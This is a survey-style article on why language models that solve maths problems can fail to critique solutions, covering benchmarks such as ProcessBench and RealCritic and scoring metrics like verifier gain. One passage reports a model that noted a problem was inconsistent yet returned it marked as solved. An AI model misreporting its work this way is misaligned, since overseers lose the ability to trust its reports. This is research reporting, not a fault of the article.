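# The gap between solving problems and critiquing solutions in language models

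## What it means to solve a problem and to critique a solution

A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. People use such models to solve mathematics and logic problems, and to judge solutions written by students or other models. A model that is good at one of these jobs is often good at the other. But models sometimes solve a problem correctly and then approve a wrong solution to it, or fail at a problem and still judge someone else's solution correctly.

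A model is a *solver* when it receives only a problem and has to solve it, and a *critic* when it receives the problem with a finished solution and has to judge that solution. In either role, most current models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they commit to an answer. *Reasoning models* are trained, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that turn out well), to write long chains of thought that check and revise earlier steps.

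### Five tasks on one problem

Take a small problem. A cyclist rides 30 km to a lake at 15 km/h and returns by the same road at 10 km/h. How long would a 75 km ride take at her average speed for the whole trip? Someone hands in this solution:

1. The ride out takes 30 ÷ 15 = 2 hours.
2. The ride back takes 30 ÷ 10 = 3 hours.
3. Her average speed is (15 + 10) ÷ 2 = 12.5 km/h.
4. At that speed, 75 km takes 75 ÷ 12.5 = 6 hours.
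5. So the ride would take 6 hours.

The cyclist covered 60 km in 5 hours, so her average speed was 12 km/h, and 75 km would take 6 hours and 15 minutes. Step 3 is wrong because it uses the plain mean of the two speeds, which is right for someone who rides for equal times at each. She rode equal distances, so she spent longer at the slower speed.

A model can *solve* the problem from its text alone. If it also sees the solution, it can give a yes-or-no *verdict* on whether the solution is correct. It can *locate* the first error (here, step 3), which is called error localization. It can *explain* the error in writing, and this explanation is the *critique*. It can also *correct* the solution by keeping steps 1 and 2 and replacing the rest.

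Published tests divide the work in much the same way. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) contrasts the "examinee", who solves the problem, with the "examiner", who must detect an error, find the first wrong step, classify the error as one of nine types, and correct it. In one prompt from *RefCritic* (2025), the critic must give a verdict together with an explanatory comment, and must not solve the problem itself.

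Step 4 shows why it makes sense to ask for the *first* error. Its arithmetic is right, since 75 ÷ 12.5 is 6, but its result is wrong, so it is unclear whether the step counts as an error. In *ProcessBench*, a test set of 3,400 step-by-step solutions with expert annotations, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ask only for the earliest error because it is debatable whether steps that follow from a false premise are themselves errors.

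A model's success can vary a lot from one task to the next. Li and colleagues had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, plant single errors in correct solutions, and then tested several models on them. On the grade-school problems, GPT-4 itself detected an error in 93% of cases and identified the right step in 84%, but chose the right error type in only 52%. It produced a correct repair in 88%, more often than it found the step. This can happen because a model can "repair" a solution by ignoring it and solving the problem from scratch.

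A model's verdict can also contradict its own explanation. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) gives an example, though it concerns flawed problems rather than flawed solutions. In one problem, a beam rests on a bed that can push but not pull, and a given gauge reading contradicts the physics. GPT-6-Astra replied that it could not solve the problem. Fable 5.1 wrote that the reading was inconsistent with the stated model of the bed, but still returned a solution marked as solved.

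### Why critics ought to do well

There are two reasons to expect good critics, and they are different reasons.

One view is that anyone who can solve a problem can also find the error in a wrong solution, by solving the problem and looking for where the two solutions diverge. In the cyclist example, the mismatch between 6 hours 15 minutes and 6 hours shows that the solution is wrong, and the mismatch between 12 km/h and 12.5 km/h suggests the error is in step 3. Li and colleagues assume this view when they argue that a model adept at mathematical reasoning should also excel at finding and fixing errors. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives a short proof for final answers. If a question has exactly one right answer, any procedure that reliably produces it can also check a proposed answer, by running once and comparing the results. Checking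 an answer is therefore no harder than finding it, apart from the comparison.

The other reason is that checking seems easier than finding, so even a model that can't solve a problem might be able to judge solutions to it. For example, Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on a theoretical computer science blog, imagines someone who must find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. There are far too many groups of 300 to try them all, and nobody knows an efficient way to search for one. But if someone proposes a group, checking it means looking up 300 × 299 ÷ 2 = 44,850 pairs, which a computer can do quickly. The P versus NP question is whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, and it remains open. *The Future of Facts* (2026) therefore goes too far when it traces the asymmetry to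 P versus NP and calls finding "provably harder" for many problems. Most computer scientists believe finding is harder for these problems, but nobody has proved it.

*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies the idea to chains of reasoning. A solution is a path of deductions from what the problem gives to what it asks for. The solver has to discover a path, while the critic only has to check whether the steps of a given path are valid. *The Future of Facts* adds that a verdict is a choice between two words, whereas a solution is a long sequence in which each step compounds the difficulty. There is also some evidence that critiquing is easier. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models judged steps in their own solutions correctly more often than they had written correct steps.

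The two expectations are compatible. If both hold, a model may judge solutions well even for problems it cannot solve, but a model that can solve a problem will also catch the error in a flawed solution to it.

### Why they can fail

The proof about final answers depends on there being one right answer, but a problem usually has many correct worked solutions. Another solver might reason that each kilometre out takes the cyclist 4 minutes and each kilometre back takes 6, so 2 km take 10 minutes and her average is 12 km/h. That solution is correct, and it contains nothing like steps 1 and 2 above. If this solver critiques the solution above by comparing it line by line with their own, the first difference is at step 1, which is correct. To find the real error, the solver has to follow the reasoning in the solution above instead of their own.

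This seems to be an obstacle for models. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggled to locate errors in students' work even when given a *reference solution*, a known correct solution to the problem. They did much better with a corrected version of the student's own solution, which keeps the student's approach. This suggests that models need more than a correct solution to critique a student's work.

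A critic that only compares final answers also misses wrong steps that lead to right answers. One solution in *ProcessBench* computes the tangent of 315° and states that sine is positive and cosine negative in the fourth quadrant. The signs are the other way round, but the quotient is still −1. Among solutions with correct final answers, the annotators found a wrong step in 3.5% for grade-school problems and in 51.8% for the hardest, olympiad-level set.

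Whether checking is easier than solving depends largely on what the checking involves. The 44,850 look-ups are mechanical and don't depend on how anyone found the group. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives cases where checking isn't easier. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it.

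Checking mathematical reasoning written in prose is often more like judging an essay. The annotators for *ProcessBench* had doctoral-level expertise and did not have to solve the problems, but they hesitated whenever they were unsure how a problem should be solved, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. The team still discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three annotators agreed, even with up to five per solution.

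Models have the same difficulty. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied critics that write a chain of thought before giving a verdict, and found that they tend to check a solution by working out their own and comparing the two. On hard problems, the critic's own solution is often wrong. In 39.1% of the cases where a critic rejected a correct solution to a hard problem, its chain of thought contained a mistake in solving the problem.

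Errors also compound for a critic as solutions get longer. Suppose a critic checks a correct 20-step solution and has an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging each step. The probability that it accepts the solution is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A more lenient critic would raise fewer false alarms but miss more wrong steps.

Some wrong steps are also persuasive. Step 3 of the cyclist's solution applies a familiar formula where its condition does not hold, and nothing in the solution draws attention to that condition. A solver who starts from the definition of average speed, total distance over total time, may never consider that formula, so writing a correct step can be easier than recognizing that a persuasive one is wrong.

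Zhou and colleagues measured something like this by giving the same critics wrong solutions from different models. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by the fairly weak Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. They compared only problems on which every solver had produced at least one wrong solution, so the drop isn't simply due to the solvers failing on different problems. They attribute it to weak solvers contradicting themselves, whereas strong solvers make a mistake early and then reason consistently from it. The general pattern also held for reasoning models.

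### Four outcomes

A model may or may not solve a given problem, and may or may not critique a given solution to it correctly. For the cyclist, the combinations look like this:

| | Critiques correctly | Critiques incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem | Answers 6 h 15 min; rejects the flawed solution and names step 3 | Answers 6 h 15 min; accepts the flawed solution, or blames a sound step |
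| Does not solve it | Answers 6 h; shown the flawed solution, names step 3 | Answers 6 h; accepts the flawed solution |

The gap between solving and critiquing consists of the cases where a model solves a problem but critiques a solution to it incorrectly, or fails to solve the problem but critiques a solution correctly. If both tasks relied on a single ability, the model would succeed at both or fail at both.

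Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026), in *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, give examples of both mixed cases. In one problem, Christina has 12 good days in a 30-day month. The first 24 days include 8 of them, and the next three days are good, neutral and good. The task is to find how many good days are left. GPT-4 correctly answered 2, while the flawed solution it was given to critique arrives at 0. GPT-4 objected to step 5 of that solution, which counts the neutral day as good. That is a mistake, but the human annotators had placed the first error earlier, where the solution computes that 30 − 24 = 6 days remain and builds on that number. The subtraction is correct, but the solution misuses the result. GPT-4 therefore recognized that the solution was wrong but mislocated the first error, so which cell the case belongs in depends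 on whether the scoring rule requires the correct location.

The tangent problem is even harder to judge. GPT-4 described exactly the mistake the annotators marked but gave the number of the next step, quite possibly because the benchmark counts steps from 0.

In the opposite direction, GPT-4 failed to find 1/a + 1/b given that a + b = 7 and a³ + b³ = 42. When shown a correct solution, which derives ab = 43/3 and so reaches 21/43, it accepted every step and gave sensible reasons. This is weaker evidence of judging without solving than it appears, because a critic that accepted everything would also have been right. A convincing case would need the critic to reject flawed solutions as well.

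### What depends on the difference

A tutor has to know the right answer and also find where a student went wrong. *MalruleLib* (2026) tested a related skill, predicting how a student with a particular misconception will answer a new problem, and found models far worse at this than at solving the problems. A tutoring system chosen for its mathematics test scores may therefore do worse than those scores suggest when it assesses a student's work.

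Training also depends on judging solutions. Wei argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train a model to do it, because training can reward whatever passes the check. In methods without outside supervision, the check is a model's own judgment, and any flawed solution it accepts is used for training as if it were correct. Rewarding correct final answers avoids relying on a critic, but Zheng and colleagues point out that it also rewards wrong steps that happen to lead to the right answer.

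Some people use models to check other models' work because it is too long or too hard for them to check alone. Jan Leike's essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* bases a research plan at OpenAI partly on the principle that evaluation is easier than generation. Under the plan, AI systems would do much of the research on making AI safe, and people would evaluate it with AI assistance. Leike allows for exceptions. If reviewers cannot run a piece of code for fear of what it might do, rewriting it could be easier than finding a hidden flaw. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, where no one was hiding flaws, critics most often missed the errors of the strongest solvers. This is a concern because people most need help checking the work of those solvers.

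## How the gap between solving and critiquing is measured

Subtracting a model's critiquing accuracy from its solving accuracy can mislead, because the two tasks have different chance levels. Suppose a model solves 70% of a set of problems with numerical answers and correctly judges 70% of the solutions to them, so the difference is zero. If half of the solutions are correct, random verdicts would be right 50% of the time, while random numbers would solve almost none of the problems. The model is therefore far above chance at solving but only moderately above chance at critiquing.

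### Chance levels

Chance depends on what the critic has to produce. It is 50% for a verdict when half the solutions are correct, about 1/n for naming the wrong step in a solution of n steps, and close to zero for a free numerical answer. (A multiple-choice problem with four options brings the solver's chance level up to 25%.) A simple correction puts chance at 0 and a perfect score at 1:

corrected score = (score − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

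When corrected for chance, the model above still scores 0.70 as a solver, but its score for judging whether solutions are correct falls to (0.70 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.40. If it also identifies the faulty step in 40% of flawed ten-step solutions, its corrected score for that task is (0.40 − 0.10) ÷ 0.90 = 0.33.

The figure of 1/n is rough. In ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues found that many first errors come early, often within the first four steps on the easier problems, so a critic that always names an early step will beat 1/n. Correcting for chance also doesn't make the tasks equally hard, since getting 40% of the way from chance to perfection may take much more skill on one task than on another. Comparing two models or two conditions on the same two scales is therefore safer than interpreting a single difference.

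### Scores for verdicts and locations

Two rates describe a critic's verdicts. The true acceptance rate, T, is the share of correct solutions that it accepts. The false acceptance rate, F, is the share of flawed solutions that it accepts. If a share c of the solutions is correct, then

verdict accuracy = c × T + (1 − c) × (1 − F)

balanced accuracy = (T + 1 − F) ÷ 2

Verdict accuracy changes with c even when the critic stays the same. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from safety testing in which 8.3% of 1,000 responses broke a rule. One judge caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless responses. Another caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge had higher plain accuracy (90% against 85%) but lower balanced accuracy (75% against 81%). A judge that cleared every response would have beaten both on plain accuracy, with 91.7%. Collot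 and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy, which after the correction for chance equals Youden's J, an older statistic from medical testing. For a critic, J = T − F.

A critic can accept a wrong solution or reject a correct one, and a single score doesn't show which mistake it makes more often. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had 12 models review 114 correct and 114 buggy pieces of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B had similar accuracy, at 69.7% and 66.2%. But GPT-4.1 accepted only 1.8% of the buggy code and rejected 58.8% of the correct code, while Llama accepted 26.3% and rejected 41.2%. Most of the 12 models erred towards rejecting code. Models that critique mathematics can err towards accepting solutions instead. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, cites one that accepted 33.6% of wrong solutions to competition problems and rejected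 16.2% of correct ones.

For error localization, the usual rule is exact match. The critic must return the number of the first wrong step, or a code meaning that there is no error, and a near miss counts as a failure. Zheng and colleagues compute the accuracy on flawed solutions, a, and on correct solutions, b, and combine them in a harmonic mean:

harmonic mean = 2ab ÷ (a + b)

They use F1 to mean the harmonic mean of a critic's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones. This differs from the ordinary F1 score, which combines precision and recall and changes with the proportion of flawed items. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs. A critic with 5% accuracy on flawed solutions and 95% on correct ones scores 2 × 5 × 95 ÷ 100 = 9.5, though its balanced accuracy, the plain average of the two, is 50%. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, scored 6.5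 on one set of competition problems, with 3.4% accuracy on flawed solutions and 98.3% on correct ones.

How bad a score of 9.5 is depends on the task. Here it is the harmonic mean of 5% accuracy on flawed solutions and 95% on correct ones. If the critic only judges whether a solution is correct, it accepts 95% of both kinds, so its verdicts carry no information. Coin flips are equally uninformative but score 50, because the harmonic mean also falls when a critic favors one verdict. If the critic must locate the error, 5% accuracy on flawed solutions can reflect some real ability. A critic that flagged 5% of ten-step solutions at random and picked a step at random would locate the error in only 0.5% of the flawed ones and score about 1.

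Models that make opposite kinds of mistakes when critiquing can also get nearly the same score. On grade-school problems, Llama-3-8B located 42.5% of the errors but accepted only 7.8% of the correct solutions, for a score of 13.1. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B located only 7.7% of the errors but accepted all the correct solutions, for a score of 14.3.

### Verifier gain

One practical use of a critic is as a filter: a solver writes solutions to a problem until the critic accepts one. What matters then is *precision*, the share of accepted solutions that are correct. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, a study of 37 models, define *verifier gain* as precision minus the solver's accuracy. It applies to any pair of solver and critic, whereas the generation–verification gap concerns a model that judges its own answers. If the solver is right with probability p,

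precision = pT ÷ (pT + (1 − p)F)

verifier gain = precision − p

If a solver gets 60 of 100 problems right, and a critic accepts 90% of the correct solutions and 40% of the wrong ones, the critic accepts 54 correct solutions and 16 wrong ones. Precision, the share of accepted solutions that are correct, is 54 ÷ 70, or about 77%, a gain of 17 points over the solver's accuracy. If the critic instead accepts 80% of the wrong solutions, it accepts 32 of them, precision falls to 54 ÷ 86, or about 63%, and the gain is 3 points. If it accepts every solution, precision is 60% and there is no gain.

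| Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Verdict accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Precision | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40% | 78% | 75% | 77% | 17 points |
| 90% | 80% | 62% | 55% | 63% | 3 points |
| 100% | 100% | 60% | 50% | 60% | 0 points |
| 30% | 5% | 56% | 62.5% | 90% | 30 points |

The last row shows a very strict critic. Its verdict accuracy is lower than that of a critic that accepts everything, but it has the largest gain because nearly every solution it accepts is correct. Lu and colleagues therefore argue that verdict accuracy is a poor guide to a critic's usefulness. However, the strict critic accepts only one solution in five, so the solver has to write many more.

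Rearranging the formula shows what the gain depends on:

verifier gain = p(1 − p)(T − F) ÷ (share of solutions accepted)

The gain is positive exactly when T exceeds F, meaning Youden's J is above zero. It shrinks as the solver's accuracy approaches 0% or 100%. The critic in the first row adds 17 points to a solver with 60% accuracy but less than 3 points to one with 95%, even if its T and F stay the same. So verifier gain measures how well a solver and a critic work together, and a small gain does not by itself indicate a poor critic.

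The formula assumes unlimited attempts and a solver that has some chance of reaching a correct solution. Suppose a solver always gets the same 60 problems out of 100 right and the other 40 wrong. With the critic in the first row, precision is still 77%, but resampling can't correct the other 40, so final accuracy stays at 60%. The critic would only help decide which answers to withhold. In practice, solvers are rarely so consistent. Lu and colleagues tried resampling with 144 solver-critic pairs, and verifier gain predicted the actual improvements better with ten attempts per problem than with three.

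### Scoring a critique by the correction it leads to

None of these scores depends on what the critique says about the error. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked graduate students in scientific fields to assess critiques that Qwen2.5-72B had written for solutions to 100 competition problems. The verdict was right in 81.3% of cases, but in almost a third of those (26.0% of all cases) the analysis was wrong, for example because the critic rejected a flawed solution without finding its real error.

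Newer models also reach correct verdicts without identifying the actual errors, to varying degrees. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) scored verdicts on proofs, then rescored them, giving credit only when the critique also matched the experts' account of the errors. Accuracy on invalid proofs fell by 12.3 points on average. In Mahmud's hardware reviews, by contrast, 94% of the correct "buggy" verdicts cited the real defect, though Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy code and correctly explained only 41% of it.

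Asking a critic to locate the error helps, but the critic can name the right step and still misunderstand it. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a counting problem about handshakes in which the critic correctly identified step 2 as wrong but then gave 22 as the corrected answer. The right answer was 12.

RealCritic scores a critic by the share of its corrected solutions that reach the right final answer. The critic goes through each supplied solution step by step, gives a verdict and the first wrong step, and then writes a corrected solution. Tang and colleagues used 2,093 problems from eight test sets, five in mathematics and three with multiple-choice questions, mostly in science. About half of the supplied solutions were correct, so a critic that accepted all of them would score about 50%.

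The averages over the eight sets were as follows:

| Model | Solving the problem directly | Correcting another model's solution |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 59.3% | 65.6% |
| Mistral Large | 58.9% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 56.0% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 55.1% |

All six models scored above 50% on average, but not on every test set. GPT-4o reached 84.6% on grade-school mathematics but 37.0% on a set of science and mathematics questions, where it would have scored higher by leaving the solutions unchanged. Tang and colleagues emphasize that o1-mini, the only reasoning model, was the best critic, though it was no better than the others at solving. But its solving score may be too low. On college mathematics, o1-mini solved 20.1% of the problems directly, while every other model solved at least 40%, but it reached 44.1%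 after critiquing its own solutions.

As with GPT-4's repairs, the model may simply have solved the problem afresh. The table makes this possibility hard to dismiss, because a critic that always did so would get the score in the middle column, which is the higher score for four of the six models. A critic therefore has to beat that score as well as 50%.

Tang and colleagues anticipated that critics might solve the problems afresh. They instructed the critic to keep the steps before the first error and continue from there, and they designed a check for critics that solve first and critique afterwards. In a manual review of 100 critiques, 98% followed the rules, so they left the check optional. But a critique written before a solution can still have no influence on it. They also tested three models on flawed solutions only, where accepting every solution would score 0%. The models averaged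 between 37.5% and 41.5%, with up to 85.3% on grade-school problems and less than 20% on olympiad ones. This rules out blanket acceptance, but a model that solved the problems afresh would also score well above zero.

A better control is to withhold the flawed solution. *What Do RTL Repair Benchmarks Actually Measure?* (Zhu and Ranawat, 2026) did this with 274 faulty pieces of hardware code. GPT-5.5 produced working code in 81.5% of cases when it saw both the specification and the faulty code, and in 76.9% when it saw only the specification. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with the faulty code, succeeding in 51.6% of cases with it and 70.0% without it. Across six models, removing the faulty code changed the success rate by between −8.5 and +18.3 points. A correct result does not prove that a model used the faulty code, though Zhu and Ranawat note that similar success rates with and without it would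 not prove that the model ignored it.

Scoring by correction also counts solving as part of critiquing, which is a drawback when comparing the two. A critic that explains why step 3 of the cyclist's solution is wrong, but then makes an arithmetic mistake in its own correction, gets no credit. The score therefore tends to miss cases where a model judges well but cannot solve the problem, which are half of what the comparison is about. Giving the correction to a second model does not fully solve this. *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026), which studies groups of models working on mathematics, reports that the solver may not take up a critique even when the reviewer is precise.

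### Design choices that create or hide a gap

Even with the same models and formulas, two studies can find different gaps because they built their tests differently.

Some tests use errors that solvers made naturally, and others plant errors in correct solutions. Planted errors are easy to make and their location is known, but they are often easier to catch. On 42 hardware designs for which Mahmud had both kinds, the 12 models missed 28 of 504 natural bugs and 9 of 504 planted ones. One possible reason is that planting a bug changes a single visible symbol, while a natural bug is part of code that a model wrote to look right. The difference was larger in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026), which tested automatic checks on answers drawn from databases. The checks that relied on a model's judgment stopped 70–90% of answers with planted errors,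 but the system as a whole stopped only 43.7% of the real wrong answers. It also stopped between a third and two-fifths of the correct answers used as controls, so it barely distinguished real errors from correct answers.

Planted errors can show whether a model misses its own errors because it lacks the knowledge to see them or because it doesn't use the knowledge it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) places the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own earlier text. It defines the "blind spot" as 1 minus the success rate on errors in the model's own text divided by the success rate on errors in the user's message. The blind spot averaged 64.5% over 14 non-reasoning models. At that average, a model that corrects 80% of errors in the user's message would correct only about 28% of the same errors in its own text. Tests in which models critique their own solutions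 can therefore give very different results from tests in which they critique someone else's.

Every localization score depends on how the steps are numbered, as GPT-4's off-by-one answer to the tangent problem suggests, and on where the solution is divided. Zheng and colleagues had a model re-divide the solutions, because some solvers had started a new paragraph after almost every line and others had put several deductions in one paragraph. Longer steps leave fewer to choose from, so a random guess is more likely to be right. Kong and colleagues question the focus on the first error, since a long proof may contain a harmless slip in notation well before the step that ruins it. A critic that passes over the slip and names the fatal step is then marked wrong. Their annotators mark fatal and recoverable errors separately.

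The test set also needs correct solutions, because a critic that rejects everything gets every verdict right when all the solutions are flawed. Ordinary correct solutions may still not expose a critic that rejects whatever looks unfamiliar. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) tests for this with equation solutions that use valid but unusual steps, such as squaring both sides and then checking each candidate in the original equation.

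Mistakes in the answer key can look like mistakes by the critic. Mahmud found that six of an initial 120 "buggy" designs were functionally equivalent to the correct ones and had failed their tests because of simulator quirks. These six accounted for half the bugs the models had apparently missed. According to *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025), when GPT-5-mini or stronger models rejected proofs that annotators had marked as correct, they had usually found a real and critical error.

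Finally, the result depends on whether the critic can reason before giving a verdict. In Mahmud's standard format, models gave the verdict first and the reason second, and in 15 cases a model's reasoning supported the opposite verdict to the one it had given. Asking three of the weaker models to trace the code step by step raised their accuracy by 11 to 16 points when the trace came before the verdict, but did not help when it came after. Solvers usually write out their reasoning before they answer, so making critics answer first can produce a gap through the format alone.

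## When models solve the problem but miss the error

A model that calculates the cyclist's time correctly but still approves the flawed solution has the information it needs to reject that solution. Researchers began documenting such failures in 2023, using models that are now several generations old. The figures from those early studies are out of date, but later experiments build on their designs.

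### The first studies, 2023 and 2024

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, split self-correction into finding a mistake and fixing it, and tested each separately. They collected 2,186 chains of thought that Google's PaLM 2 wrote for five kinds of puzzle: sorting words, tracking objects as they change places, logical deduction, multi-step arithmetic and completing sequences of brackets. In one chain, PaLM 2 sorts four words, drops "hypochlorite" from the list at step 4, and still ends with all four words in the right order. People can easily see the mistakes. Annotators without special training marked the first wrong step for four of the puzzle types, with agreement of at least 0.979 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

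Five models then had to name the first wrong step or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best, with 52.9% accuracy, when it answered only yes or no for each step. Letting it reason about each step first lowered its overall accuracy to 43.4%, although its accuracy on tracking objects rose from 65.3% to 90.7%. On logical deduction, it fell from 67.7% to 10.3%. Tyen and colleagues suspect that the more a model writes about each step, the more chances it has to flag a correct step as wrong.

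To test whether PaLM 2 could fix its mistakes, Tyen and colleagues told it where the first one was in each of its wrong answers. PaLM 2 kept the earlier steps, made up to eight attempts to produce a different version of the faulty step, and continued to a new answer. Depending on the task, this corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, compared with 5% to 22% when it was given a randomly chosen step instead. They conclude that finding mistakes is the bottleneck.

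That conclusion is reasonable, but "fixing" here means little more than trying again from the right place, and most wrong answers stayed wrong. The procedure also turned up to 11% of the right answers wrong, and the team calculated that a model starting at 99% accuracy on tracking objects would drop to 92.8%. They chose tasks that PaLM 2 does badly on, so the experiment doesn't show a good solver failing as a critic.

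*MR-GSM8K* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested critics on problems that models could already solve. It drew on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems on which the best models of the time scored above 80%, and added variants that ask for a program or for a missing input. A small mathematics model wrote 2,999 solutions, about half of them flawed. The critic had to judge whether each solution was correct and, if it wasn't, name the first wrong step and explain the error. GPT-4-Turbo rejected 91.8% of the flawed solutions, but it identified the first wrong step in only 48.8% of them and also explained the error correctly in 46.3%. It wrongly rejected 30.5% of the correct solutions.

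Claude 3 Sonnet and DeepSeek-v2 solved GSM8K problems nearly as well as GPT-4, yet they trailed GPT-4-Turbo by more than 20 points on a combined score for the three tasks. Zeng and colleagues chose the weights in that score to spread the models apart, which could make the figure misleading, but the raw results agree with it. The two models located 25.2% and 26.8% of the errors.

On Zeng and colleagues' test, MetaMath-70B, a model tuned on mathematics problems, scored 0, and a smaller one, WizardMath, accepted almost every solution. Such models tended to ignore the instructions and solve the problem instead, so the score reflects a failure to act as critics at all. General models had a milder version of this problem. After seeing three worked examples, two with correct solutions and one with a flawed solution, Claude 3 Haiku rejected only 8.1% of flawed solutions, down from 51.7% without them.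 Scores on this test have since risen. In *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025), the open model Qwen2.5-32B reaches 55.6 on the combined score, above the 50.5 that GPT-4-Turbo got without examples.

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) puts the idea in its most general form: models learn to produce expert-like outputs without the understanding that people need in order to produce them. The hypothesis is a comparison with people. Write g for performance at generating and u for performance at understanding. Then for a given task,

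if g(human) = g(model), then u(human) − u(model) > ε

where ε is some reasonably large margin. To test it, the researchers had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and human workers do 13 language tasks, such as continuing a dialogue or summarizing an article. Each task came in two forms, writing a response and choosing the correct one from several. On 10 of the 13, at least one of the models beat people at writing and lost to them at choosing. With summaries, GPT-4 always chose correctly when the wrong options were off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong.

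Raw scores for writing and choosing are hard to compare, because many responses count as correct when a model writes one but only one option does when it chooses. Comparing models with people deals with this problem, but the result then describes only how models perform relative to humans. It does not show that GPT-4 was worse at choosing than at writing. In addition, none of the tasks were mathematical.

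### ProcessBench and the arrival of reasoning models

By late 2024 grade-school problems had become too easy to separate the best models, and Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench mostly from competition problems. It has 400 solutions to GSM8K problems and 1,000 each from three harder sets, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open models wrote the solutions, and in each set half of them reach the right final answer. The critic can reason before it names the earliest wrong step. These are some of the results, scored by the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed and on correct solutions:

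| Critic | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 76.2 | 61.8 | 54.6 | 52.2 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 65.8 | 52.1 | 32.5 | 31.7 | 45.5 |

The top two are reasoning models. On Omni-MATH, o1-mini located 74.8% of the errors and accepted 91.7% of the correct solutions, compared with 45.2% and 65.6% for GPT-4o. o1-mini's lead over the open models is larger than it looks, because their scores come from majority votes over eight attempts and o1-mini had only one. With a single attempt, the average score of QwQ-32B-Preview, an open model, fell from 71.5 to about 49.

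One of QwQ's critiques shows how it can find an error when it has room to reason at length. The problem is to find an angle n between 0° and 180° with the same cosine as 568°, and the flawed solution relies on the rule that cos θ = cos(180° − θ). The critique first expresses doubt about the rule and goes through several identities that don't settle whether it holds. It then tests θ = 30°, finds that the two sides have opposite signs, and correctly identifies the step that contains the error.

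Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model tuned for mathematics, is at the bottom of the table. It does worse on every set than Qwen2.5-72B, the general model of the same size. It rarely reports an error. On Omni-MATH, it accepted 96.3% of the correct solutions but located only 19.0% of the errors.

ProcessBench doesn't include scores for how well models solve problems, so it can't directly measure the gap between solving and critiquing. But Zheng and colleagues remark that open models had nearly caught up with proprietary ones at solving problems, while remaining far behind at critiquing solutions.

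### Locating an error with the answer in hand

*LLMs cannot spot math errors* tests six models as both solvers and critics, varying how much help the critic receives. The first dataset has 1,002 student solutions to grade-school problems, averaging about six steps. The second has 2,077 model-written solutions to competition problems from MATH, averaging 13 steps. Every solution contains an error, and the critic only has to identify the first wrong step. Choosing a step at random succeeds 18.3% of the time on the first dataset and 9.5% on the second.

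The critic worked under three conditions. In the first, it saw only the problem and the student's flawed solution. In the second, it also saw the reference solution. In the third, it first used the reference solution to correct the student's solution, then compared the corrected version with the original. The table gives all results in percent.

| Problems | Model | Solves | Locates error, no help | With reference | With corrected version |
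|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade school | Llama-3-70B | 81.0 | 42.5 | 49.5 | 61.3 |
| | Llama-3.1-70B | 88.8 | 49.1 | 58.0 | 64.2 |
| | Llama-3.1-405B | 92.2 | 49.9 | 62.4 | 64.8 |
| | GPT-4o | 77.5 | 54.5 | 63.6 | 64.6 |
| | LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 83.9 | 54.9 | 64.1 | 63.7 |
| | Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 83.1 | 45.0 | 30.4 | 19.1 |
| Competition | Llama-3-70B | 48.2 | 19.6 | 24.1 | 33.0 |
| | Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9 | 24.5 | 34.2 | 38.4 |
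| | Llama-3.1-405B | 69.8 | 24.1 | 39.5 | 47.9 |
| | GPT-4o | 76.2 | 39.3 | 43.7 | 49.4 |
| | LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 85.4 | 42.5 | 49.7 | 51.1 |
| | Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 87.3 | 21.9 | 28.5 | 21.5 |

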